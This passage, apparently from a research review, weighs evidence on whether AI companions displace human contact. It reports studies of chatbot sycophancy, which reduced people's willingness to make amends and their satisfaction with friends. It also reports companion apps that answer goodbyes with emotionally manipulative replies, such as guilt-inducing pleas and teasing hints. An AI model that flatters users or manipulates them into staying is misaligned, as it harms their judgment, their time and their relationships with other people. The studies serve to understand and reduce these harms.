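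Fang has suggested that a future study recruit people who already have severe loneliness or depression and include a group without AI, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*. Lonely participants would not necessarily be isolated, so to test Dunn's suggestion, researchers would also have to ask them how many people they had spoken to that week.

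## Does regular AI use reduce time with people?

The chatbot trials lasted four weeks at most, and many participants used a companion only because researchers asked them to. People who choose to use AI may continue for years, which gives any change in their friendships time to develop. Researchers have studied these regular users by surveying them repeatedly, comparing what they wrote online before and after they started using a companion, and paying them to stop.

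Cause and effect are hard to separate in surveys of these users, as they were in Fang and colleagues' finding that heavier ChatGPT users socialised less.

### Does loneliness or chatbot use come first?

Repeated surveys can at least show the order of events. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months, asking each time about the previous four months. People reported how often they had used chatbots socially, such as for company or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, writes that 26% to 30% reported some social use at any one time.

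Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next. Those who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated by the following survey. Chatbot use and feelings of isolation could therefore reinforce each other.

But the researchers found only half of the cycle when they used a broader measure of social connection instead of the single question about isolation. People who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected.

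Dunn thinks the results differ because the broader measure reflects a fairly stable view of oneself that a few months of chatbot use would not change (Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). That is plausible, but answers to a single question also vary more by chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

Knowing the order of events doesn't establish the cause either, because something else may have led to both the chatbot use and the loneliness. Folk and Dunn accounted for events such as house moves and breakups, but not for gradual changes such as a friendship slowly fading. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

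Neither measure recorded how much time people spent with others. The study is therefore better evidence about loneliness than about displacement.

### Character.AI users with few confidants

In the Stanford survey, Zhang and colleagues asked 1,131 Character.AI users how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters, using two questions adapted from the Lubben scale. Users whose network of confidants was one standard deviation smaller were only slightly more likely, by about three percentage points, to name companionship as their main reason for using the platform.

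People who said they used Character.AI for companionship scored about half a point lower on a seven-point scale of well-being than others who used it as intensively. The questions covered life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. The gap was wider among those who used it more intensively or told their chatbots more about themselves.

Of the conversations in which users disclosed a lot, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People who confide in a chatbot about such things may well have been unhappy before they started using it.

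A news summary from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), gives the impression that users with few confidants suffer most from relying on a chatbot for company. It reports that intense use among people with smaller social networks was associated with poor well-being, especially when they mainly wanted company.

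The 2026 paper doesn't support that account, because it found no evidence that the size of a person's network changed how companionship use related to well-being. The table uses the paper's estimates to compare four kinds of user. Each figure shows how many points higher or lower their well-being is, on the seven-point scale, than that of a user with an average-sized network who mainly uses Character.AI for something other than companionship.

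| | Mainly uses it for something else | Mainly uses it for companionship |
|---|---|---|
| Average network | 0 | −0.22 |
| Network one standard deviation smaller | −0.49 | −0.78 |

Isolated people who use the chatbot for companionship have the lowest well-being of the four groups, as the news summary implies. But having few confidants goes with lower well-being whatever people use the chatbot for, and so does using it for companionship. Those two gaps add up to 0.71 points, leaving only 0.07 points that the combination might explain, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

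Only about 130 people named companionship as their main purpose, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.28 points worse to 0.14 points better. Zhang and colleagues also used a broader definition, based on how people described their chatbots, which counted about half the sample as companionship users. Under this definition, the extra difference was almost exactly zero.

The result for intensity conflicts with the news summary more directly. More intensive use was associated with higher well-being across all users, most strongly among people with small networks. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity was associated with about 0.36 more points of well-being for people with small networks, 0.25 for those with average networks and 0.14 for those with large ones. Zhang and colleagues interpret the same numbers as a sign that heavy use weakens the benefit of having friends. A survey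 taken at one time can't establish which interpretation is correct. The intensity scale also included an item on being proud to tell people about using chatbots, so it measured enthusiasm as well as hours.

### The same users a year later

The researchers surveyed the group again after an average of 12 months, this time asking how much time people spent with others in person. Of the 1,182 people in the enlarged first survey, 439 returned; many of the others had left the recruitment platform. *Living with AI Companions* reports that the most intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but no adjustment can establish what happened to the heavy users who did not return.

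Some people came to rely on chatbots more for company. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, 173 had described them in terms of companionship in the first survey, and 217 did so in the second. People who used Character.AI heavily at the start also tended to use it more for companionship later, whatever their original purpose. A survey only of people who download an app for company would therefore miss some who later use it that way.

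In the second survey, heavier users tended to spend less time with people. The coefficient was −0.17 for intensity of use, −0.15 for self-disclosure and −0.14 for companionship. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intensive than average would typically be at about the 43rd percentile for time spent with people. This is consistent with displacement, though the difference is modest.

We would also expect this result if people with less company used chatbots more. The researchers didn't ask about in-person time in the first survey, so they cannot tell whether it fell, or even compare people who started with the same amount of company.

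The researchers tried to check their results by simulating how much people had used chatbots between the two surveys. Heavier use still went with lower well-being, but the association was weaker when simulated use was closer to people's use in the first survey. Because the simulation drew only on the two surveys, the researchers could not tell from it whether people lost company first or started using chatbots more first.

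*Living with AI Companions* also argues that heavy users had lower well-being mainly because they spent less time with people. The argument has two steps. More intensive use goes with less in-person time (−0.17), and more in-person time goes with higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives the part of the association that runs through time with people:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

After accounting for time with people, the remaining association between intensity of use and well-being was −0.06. It was not statistically significant, but the estimate was more than twice as large as the part explained by time with people. Time with people therefore accounts for perhaps a quarter to a third of a small association.

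### Two weeks without AI

An experiment can avoid the problem of which came first by changing people's AI use and measuring the effect on their social lives. Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. They recruited Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop. Of the 625 participants, 306 had to abstain for two weeks and 319 for one day.

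A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from any device. Participants completed regular surveys and, on most other days, reported how many people they had interacted with and how long they had socialised.

| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| In-person interaction | +0.18 |
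| Feeling supported | +0.10 |
| Satisfaction with social life | +0.14, not statistically significant |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13, not statistically significant |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05, not statistically significant |

These effects are small, but they come from random assignment, which makes them better evidence of cause than the Character.AI surveys. The differences in the number of daily interactions and in time spent socialising also grew over the fortnight, which suggests that people changed their habits gradually, perhaps because it takes a few days to get used to asking a colleague instead of a chatbot.

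Participants who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from giving it up, although they should have if AI displaced human contact simply by taking up time. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so stopping changes more of what they do. People who signed up early may also differ from later users in other ways.

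Two weeks after the experiment, the group that had abstained for longer was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Its members said they were using AI less than the other group, although usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no clear difference. The group that abstained for longer may have kept up some of the contact they made while abstaining. But only 442 of the original participants answered this survey, so the larger figure doesn't show that the benefit had grown.

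By the end of the experiment, 14% of the two-week group had dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group. Money is a likely reason, since the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining and the one-day group only $5.71. If people whose social lives were getting busier tended to find the surveys a nuisance, the $80 might have kept them in the two-week group while they left the one-day group. The people remaining in the one-day group would then look lonelier even if AI had no effect. Zhao and colleagues reanalysed the data to allow for unequal dropout and got similar results, but such methods can correct only for differences the researchers measured.

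Participants also knew they were giving up AI for two weeks. They may have expected to become more sociable, and so made more effort to do so or remembered conversations more readily. The comparison group abstained for a day, partly to reduce such effects. Participants' mood and overall well-being did not clearly improve, which is also evidence against a general lift from the money or a sense of achievement.

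Some of the benefit may have come from a break from screens. In 9.2% of the written answers, people said that spending less time on their devices gave them more free time or fewer distractions. A group that gave up another website for two weeks would have shown how much of the effect was specific to AI.

The experiment provides little evidence about companionship. For 84% of participants, productivity was the most frequent reason for using ChatGPT, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected. The experiment mainly tested whether AI replaces the small exchanges that come with asking people for help. Taking an AI companion away from someone who talks to it every night could have quite different results, because that person would also lose company.

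### Replika users on Reddit

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit posts to study people who had chosen an AI companion. The researchers identified Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They compared 1,984 of these users with people from forums about other chatbots, people from forums about voice assistants, and people who did not post about AI assistants.

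To make the comparison fairer, the researchers matched Replika users with people who had posted similar things, equally often and with similar signs of distress, during the first year. They then compared how each group changed. For example, if the share of posts expressing loneliness rose from 1.0% to 1.6% among Replika users and from 1.0% to 1.1% among the matched people, the extra rise would be half a percentage point.

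The share of posts that a language classifier labelled as lonely rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups. In another analysis, Yuan and colleagues give the difference as 63% to 106%, which sounds far larger because such posts are rare. Language suggesting suicidal thoughts also increased more among Replika users.

This method accounts for lasting differences between the groups, such as Replika users always having been lonelier, but it cannot rule out the effect of something that happened shortly before a person joined the forum. One user whose post the researchers paraphrase was losing friends, living on a fixed income and asking whether Replika was worth the cost. One of the 18 companion users they interviewed had lost his girlfriend and chosen a celebrity chatbot because its positive outlook resembled hers. Either could easily have written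 more about loneliness in the following year even without using a chatbot.

The start date is another problem. Yuan and colleagues counted from each person's first post in a Replika forum, which may have come months after they started using the app. This also places all their posts in those forums in the second year. People often go there to discuss loneliness and attachment, so joining could increase their use of lonely language even if they felt no lonelier.

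Replika users' writing also became more focused on other people, though someone who writes "she" about a chatbot may appear more interested in people than before. A more direct measure is how often Replika users replied to others compared with starting their own posts. This fell relative to the voice-assistant group and rose slightly relative to people who did not post about AI. None of the measures covered contact away from Reddit.

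In the interviews, some people said an AI companion gave them social confidence or a chance to rehearse, while others said they relied on it too much and withdrew from people. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, said the effects depend heavily on context, and that "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us" (Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*).

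### Could companions widen social inequality?

Three researchers in Singapore think the mixed results reflect differences between users. Zhang Qiyang, Liu Nan and Zhang Renwen, who also worked on the Replika study, published "How AI companions could deepen social inequality" in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes the paper as a framework built from existing research, not a new trial.

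The argument resembles the "rich get richer" pattern in Kraut's second internet study. People with strong families and friendships use an AI companion to supplement them, for example by rehearsing a difficult conversation or calming down until a friend is free, while people with little support use it as a substitute. Over time, the second group may lose practice and become worse at dealing with people, which the researchers call social deskilling. They also argue that harm is most likely when several protections fail at once. A lonely man with no friend to notice he is struggling and no access to a therapist depends more on the app being safe, and many countries regulate such apps as ordinary consumer products.

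The argument combines two claims, that isolated people use AI companions more as substitutes for human contact and that doing so leaves them worse off. The Character.AI survey gives some support to the first, since people with fewer confidants were slightly more likely to want company from a chatbot. It does not show that seeking company from a chatbot is associated with greater harm for isolated people.

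Even if companions affected every user equally, they could still widen the gap in human contact between isolated and well-connected people. Suppose regular use reduces each user's human contact by half an hour a week, and that three in ten isolated people use a companion, compared with one in ten well-connected people. Isolated people would lose an average of nine minutes a week and well-connected people three. Each isolated user would also lose a larger share of the contact they had. But if regular use increased contact by half an hour, the gap would narrow. The inequality argument therefore depends on companions displacing human contact, which the surveys have not established.

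### Does isolation change the effect?

Some surveys suggest the opposite, with isolated people appearing to benefit most. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 and over in Guangzhou, China. The 168 who used AI for companionship were less lonely than the others, after adjustment for factors such as health and living arrangements. The researchers measured human support with the full six-question Lubben scale, so they could check whether the difference in loneliness depended on it.

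Companionship users scored lower on the three-item UCLA loneliness scale, and the difference was larger among less connected people. It was 1.6 points at the lower quartile for connectedness, 1.1 at the median and 0.7 at the upper quartile.

These differences are too large to attribute to a chatbot. By comparison, the phone calls from students in Texas lowered scores on the same scale by about 1.1 points. The Guangzhou researchers surveyed people only once and did not draw a random sample, so among the least connected people, AI users may have differed from non-users in confidence, curiosity or willingness to try new things. The scale's question about companionship may also have widened the gap. Among the AI users, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier.

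In the Guangzhou survey, Chen and colleagues compared people who used AI for companionship with people who did not, while everyone in the Stanford survey already used Character.AI. The Stanford participants were also much younger, with three quarters aged 35 or under, and their survey mainly measured general well-being. Given these differences, both sets of results could be accurate.

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. It also cites research linking heavier use to loneliness and dependence. The Japanese result may not apply to isolated people, since it concerns loneliness rather than isolation.

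| Study | Who might respond differently | What researchers found | Time with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, United States | People with few confidants | Companionship use went with lower well-being, whatever the size of the network | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues, China | Older people with low Lubben scores | Companionship use went with less loneliness, most of all in this group | Not measured as an outcome |
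| Japanese study | Very lonely people | Companion use went with higher well-being, most of all in this group | Not reported in the summary |

None of these comparisons shows whether isolated people lose or gain human contact when they use a companion. Two studies came closest to measuring this, the 12-month Character.AI survey and the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The survey recorded in-person time only once, and its lowest category was less than ten minutes a day, so someone already in that category could lose most of their remaining contact without changing their answer. Zhao and colleagues compared people by account age and daily AI use, but their main analyses did not separate isolated participants from the rest. People with nobody to ask for help may have gained nothing from giving up ChatGPT, or even lost some company, and the average would not show it.

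Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that researchers still don't know whether chatbots help severely lonely people, and that such people may be more vulnerable to becoming isolated. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. To find out whether chatbots make people less inclined to seek human company, researchers would need to run a trial with people who have very little of it and track whom they see.

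## Do a model's warmth and flattery change how users relate to people?

Surveys of regular users combine people whose chatbots are affectionate with people whose chatbots are formal. If the effect on human contact depends on how a companion behaves, the average across all users is a poor guide to the effect of any one product. Experiments can isolate the effect of behaviour by giving similar people versions of the same model that behave differently.

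### Five levels of warmth

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the 2,028 UK adults they had surveyed about AI companionship to one of five versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The versions differed in how much they engaged in relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that invites a bond, such as claiming to have feelings, talking about themselves or showing a personal interest in the user. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and the other half debated UK policy.

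To create the five versions, the researchers changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They generated thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and one distant, and used them to find a direction in those numbers that made warm replies more likely. They then added a multiple of that direction:

adjusted activations = ordinary activations + λ × learned direction

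The multiplier λ ranged from −1, which made the model most distant, to +1, which made it warmest. At 0, the model behaved as usual. Written instructions would have been simpler, but a user can often override them by asking the model to talk like a close friend. In the researchers' tests, such requests barely affected the adjusted model.

### Liking fell while attachment grew

After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm versions and partly because they came to like the distant ones more. Participants did not rate the warm versions as more helpful than the distant ones at any point.

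People found the moderately relationship-seeking version (λ = 0.5) the most engaging and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also had another AI model score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 release was about as relationship-seeking as their model at λ = 0.28, and the trend was upward, so commercial models were approaching the level that had the strongest effects in the trial.

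The researchers' main measure of attachment was separation distress. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations with the AI were over. This distress was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose in every group over the month, even as people felt less understood by the model, and it rose faster with the warmer versions. But most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

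At the end, participants could finish immediately or spend extra time, for no extra pay, saying goodbye to the AI. About 44% chose to say goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than the others (66 points compared with 36). People who had talked to a relationship-seeking version were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one session, warmth made no clear difference to this interest a month later.

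Kirk and colleagues then counted how many individuals showed signs of dependency, which they defined as liking the model less over the month but feeling sadder when the week's conversations ended. This applied to 23% of participants. The rate was roughly 25% among people who had a relationship-seeking version and 21% among those who had a distant one, or one extra case for every 23 people. Real AI companions usually combine warmth with personal conversation. When the researchers compared people who had both with people who debated policy with a distant version, they found one extra case for every 11 people.

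These signs are much milder than the word "dependency" suggests. The researchers sorted people by whether each rating rose or fell, so someone whose liking slipped from 75 to 73 while their sadness rose from 20 to 24 could count as showing signs of dependency. Nobody tested whether these people found it hard to stop or gave up anything to keep talking to the model.

### No change in social health

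Participants completed an eight-item UCLA loneliness scale and the Lubben scale before and after the month, and Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into a measure of social health. Social health was 0.04 standard deviations better with the relationship-seeking versions than with the distant ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (uncertainty range −0.02 to 0.10). A large effect in either direction is therefore unlikely.

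This result is better evidence about loneliness than about displacement. The Lubben scale is slow to register changes in contact, and the researchers did not ask how many hours people spent with others. As in the ChatGPT trial, the main comparison is between versions of a chatbot, so it would miss any displacement that all the versions caused equally.

In De Freitas's experiments, people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot that made them feel heard. The UK trial helps answer a question those experiments left open, which is whether feeling heard has lasting benefits. Participants felt 10 points more understood by the relationship-seeking versions, and their mood after a conversation was slightly better. Yet after a month, their social and emotional health was no better than that of people who had the distant versions. Feeling heard may therefore explain the short-term relief without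 leading to benefits that last a month.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the model's warmth. After a month, people who discussed their feelings and personal lives had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group improved and the personal group did not change. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the personal group missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm, though they did not randomly assign people to the one-session study.

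### Flattery after a quarrel

The trial could not fully separate warmth from sycophancy, a model's habit of affirming the user's views and reasoning regardless of merit. When Kirk and colleagues tested a wider range of settings, from λ = −1.5 to 1.5, the model's average sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%. Users who seemed to respond to the model's friendly tone might therefore have been responding to its agreement with them.

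Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, varied warmth and flattery separately. They asked 804 people to imagine a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Each person then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. People who read a reply that took their side were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The style made no clear difference. In another experiment, whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a person also made no clear difference.

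In a more realistic test, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic version felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in an earlier version of the paper that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or how they might see things.

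Suppose a woman argues with her sister about who should look after their mother, then describes the argument to a chatbot that agrees with everything she says. If she would otherwise have rung to apologise, and the sisters used to talk for an hour every Sunday, the chatbot has deprived her of many more hours of human contact than she spent typing. But Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do and did not follow up to see who apologised. The sisters could also start talking again because the other one rings first.

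Chatbots that people actually use have also been sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, many of them now out of date, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Given 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

### Flattery and satisfaction with friends

Turkle predicts that easy company will make people judge their friends more harshly. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five studies. It mainly compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Both used GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone.

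In the first study, 228 people said what kind of support they wanted when they needed advice. They wanted understanding and reassurance about their own worth much more from people close to them than from AI, but valued information about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots. The sycophantic one scored higher for understanding and reassurance, the support that people in the first study preferred to get from those close to them. It also scored higher for making people feel sure of what to do next, but no higher for information.

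In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed a problem with a chatbot, and then imagined raising the same problem with that person. After the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need more effort to make the person understand (0.18 standard deviations) and were more likely to feel that they had talked about the problem enough (0.26). The second result is closer to evidence of displacement, because someone who feels they have discussed a problem enough has one less reason to ring a friend.

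In the fourth study, which lasted three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to the sycophantic chatbot, the neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. People in the three chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal decisions.

| Outcome over three weeks | Sycophantic chatbot compared with neutral chatbot |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions, 1 to 7 | 5.51 compared with 5.70 |
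| Time spent with other people | No clear difference (−0.03 SD) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference (−0.08 SD) |
| How much more understood people felt by humans than by the chatbot | 0.13 points compared with 0.56 |
| How far people preferred friends and family to the chatbot for advice | Preference weaker by 0.37 points |

The difference in satisfaction is small, equivalent to one person in five moving down one step on the seven-point scale. It supports part of Turkle's argument, since people who talked to the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives even though they spent as much time with others. But they did not feel clearly less understood by those people. Ibrahim and colleagues think people were less satisfied because they compared their friends with the chatbot, which made them feel almost as understood as their friends did. This narrower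 gap between friends and chatbot statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction, but the evidence that it caused the difference is only suggestive because the researchers could not randomly assign the gap.

Three weeks may be too short for dissatisfaction to affect how often people see each other. A man who finds his friends slightly disappointing in March may still meet them every Friday and start making excuses only in the summer, or he may decide that they are worth the trouble. Researchers would have to follow the same people for longer to find out which is more common.

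The researchers asked about satisfaction and social time in weekly surveys, but the group without AI completed only the first and last surveys. The results on these two measures therefore compare only one chatbot with another. They do not show whether flattery lowered people's satisfaction with their friends or the neutral chatbot raised it.

The design may also have made flattery more harmful than it usually is. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. They also edited the neutral chatbot's replies to remove affirming language that the model would normally use. The difference between the two chatbots could therefore be larger than that between two real products.

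Ibrahim and colleagues ran a further experiment with 1,099 people to test whether satisfaction falls because a flattering chatbot takes the user's side against their friends. One conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' findings about apologies. One possible reason is that, in the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with replies that said the user was wrong, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with a neutral chatbot. Some of the difference in willingness to apologise may therefore have come from the criticism rather than the flattery.

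In the fifth study, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Apps that delay a goodbye

Warmth and flattery make people want to return. Some companion apps also make it harder to leave by sending the guilt-inducing and teasing replies that Knox and colleagues describe. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how common such replies are and whether they work.

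Researchers had GPT-4o exchange four messages with companions on six popular apps and then send each a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Of 1,000 replies from five of the apps, 37.4% were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, produced no manipulative replies out of 200. Because the conversations were so brief, the manipulation did not depend on a long relationship.

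In an experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly chose the chatbot's reply, and participants could then leave or keep chatting.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary, friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
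| Grabbing the user's arm, in a described action | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user had not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it existed only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The paper describes the effect as up to 14 times more engagement, but even the most effective reply kept people for only about 80 seconds longer than an ordinary goodbye. If that reply worked equally well every night, it would add about 40 minutes a month. It would probably work less well once users learned that the "one more thing" it promised was rarely interesting.

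People stayed because the hint made them curious or because several of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, including one participant who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

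Guilt did not explain why people stayed, which appears to count against De Freitas's own idea that caring for a needy companion could displace care for people, but participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. The woman in Singapore who felt bad about leaving LOVOT alone had lived with it for a week, and guilt may take that long to develop. A second experiment found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, but it did not test the plea.

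Crude manipulation may drive users away from an app. When 1,137 people read one of these replies, the plea and the grabbed arm made them much more likely to say they would stop using the app. The hint did not, even though it kept people chatting longest. In a summary for a Harvard talk, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity had less effect on people who noticed the manipulation. Companies therefore have more commercial reason to avoid the plea and the grabbed arm than to avoid the hint.

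De Freitas and colleagues did not ask what people would have done with the extra time. A user delayed at midnight mainly loses sleep. The same reply could do more harm to a housebound woman who is trying to end the chat because her neighbour has just rung the doorbell.

### What short-term ratings miss

Developers often train chatbots to give the kind of reply people prefer, usually judged after a short exchange. This works well if people's first impressions match what is good for them later, but the experiments suggest that they often don't.

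| Behaviour | What people preferred or did at first | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking | Found it 11 points more engaging | Advantage fell to 4 points; no clear benefit to social health |
| Sycophancy | 54.6% chose it over two alternatives | Less satisfaction with other people over three weeks |
| A hint of something more at goodbye | Stayed about 80 seconds longer | Not measured |

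A developer relying on first-session ratings from the UK trial would overestimate, by a factor of nearly three, how much more engaging people found warmth a month later. It might also miss that people were coming to like the distant versions more. Ratings collected after several weeks would correct much of this error, but they are slower and more expensive to collect, and a company may have replaced the model by the time they arrive.

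Waiting longer to ask users for ratings would not solve the problem with flattery, because its appeal did not fade. Over three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, whereas people in the UK trial felt less understood over time. The models, topics and questions differed, so it is hard to know why. If users go on liking flattery, even a rating after a year could favour it. The harm is to their relationships with other people, so a developer would have to ask about those separately.

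Users also have some reason to prefer a warm model. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement fades in good friendships too. People in the UK trial still found the warm versions slightly more engaging at the end. A pleasant ten-minute conversation has some value even if it has no effect a month later. The conflict becomes serious when that enjoyment harms the user in other ways, for example by making them less likely to apologize to a sister or less satisfied with their friends.

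Developers can train models to flatter less even though users like flattery. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that the company's assistant, Claude, was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. It was sycophantic more often when users pushed back. Anthropic trained newer models on invented conversations of this kind. In a difficult test based on real conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. Claude models graded the test, and other changes between the two versions may have contributed to the drop.

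### Isolated people

None of these experiments recruited people for their lack of human contact, and some required participants to have such contact. In Ibrahim and colleagues' third study, participants had to name someone they would normally turn to for advice. Cheng and colleagues' live experiment required a conflict with another person. Someone with nobody to confide in or argue with could not have given a meaningful answer in either study.

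Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether people with weaker social networks responded differently in the three-week study, and found no difference in the main outcomes, such as whether they preferred the chatbot for advice. Those outcomes did not include satisfaction with social life. People with weaker networks in a general sample may also have a partner and several colleagues.

Flattery could matter less to isolated people, because they have fewer friends to seem disappointing by comparison, but it could also matter more. If a widow's only regular visitor is a volunteer who is sometimes tired and forgets what she said last week, a chatbot that always seems fascinated might make those visits feel hardly worth the effort. If she cancelled them, she would lose most of her human contact, whereas a student who feels the same about one friend can see another.

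Companies cannot determine from their chat records whether a model's warmth and flattery change how users relate to people. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whom users would have asked if they had not asked Claude. Researchers could give isolated people warm, neutral or flattering versions of the same companion, give a similar group no companion, and record everyone's visits and calls for at least six months. They should also ask the visitors whether they still feel welcome.

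## How should companion models steer users toward other people?

A companion steers users toward people when it encourages or helps them to have contact with others. This can be as simple as saying goodnight promptly when the user does, or as involved as arranging a phone call. Some developers and lawmakers now ask for this, mostly without specifying how. None of the chatbot trials by De Freitas, Li, Guingrich, Fang, Kirk and their colleagues compared a companion that encouraged human contact with one that did not, so the evidence for each method is indirect.

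### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, includes a rule called "Respect real-world ties" (OpenAI, 2025). Under this rule, models should support users' connection to the wider world, even if users see them as companions. They must not enter any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire" for meaningful contact with people. The rule has root status, the highest in the Spec, so neither users nor companies that build apps on the models may switch it off.

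Bloom thinks AI companions weaken the desire for human contact, and Turkle thinks they weaken the capacity for it. The rule covers both worries but not the amount of contact, so a model could comply while a user spent less time with people, as long as the user still wanted human contact and was capable of it.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with sample replies. When a user confesses romantic feelings for the chatbot, the chatbot in the approved reply warmly says that such feelings are fine if they don't harm other relationships or lead to withdrawal. In the forbidden reply, it claims a special connection and tells the user not to worry about anyone else. When another user wants to stop talking to friends who never understand, the chatbot in the approved reply accepts that a short break can help, warns that cutting everyone off could be lonelier, and asks whether the user has told the friends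 how they feel or could talk to someone else. Both examples work best for people who already have someone in their lives.

A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revised version organised around five values, including human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and judged them philosophically and practically similar. He was judging the document as a whole, so the rule on real-world ties may still have changed in wording or rank.

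A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. One reason, according to *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside OpenAI, is that a model's behaviour comes partly from how its deliberate design generalises, which can produce behaviour nobody intended.

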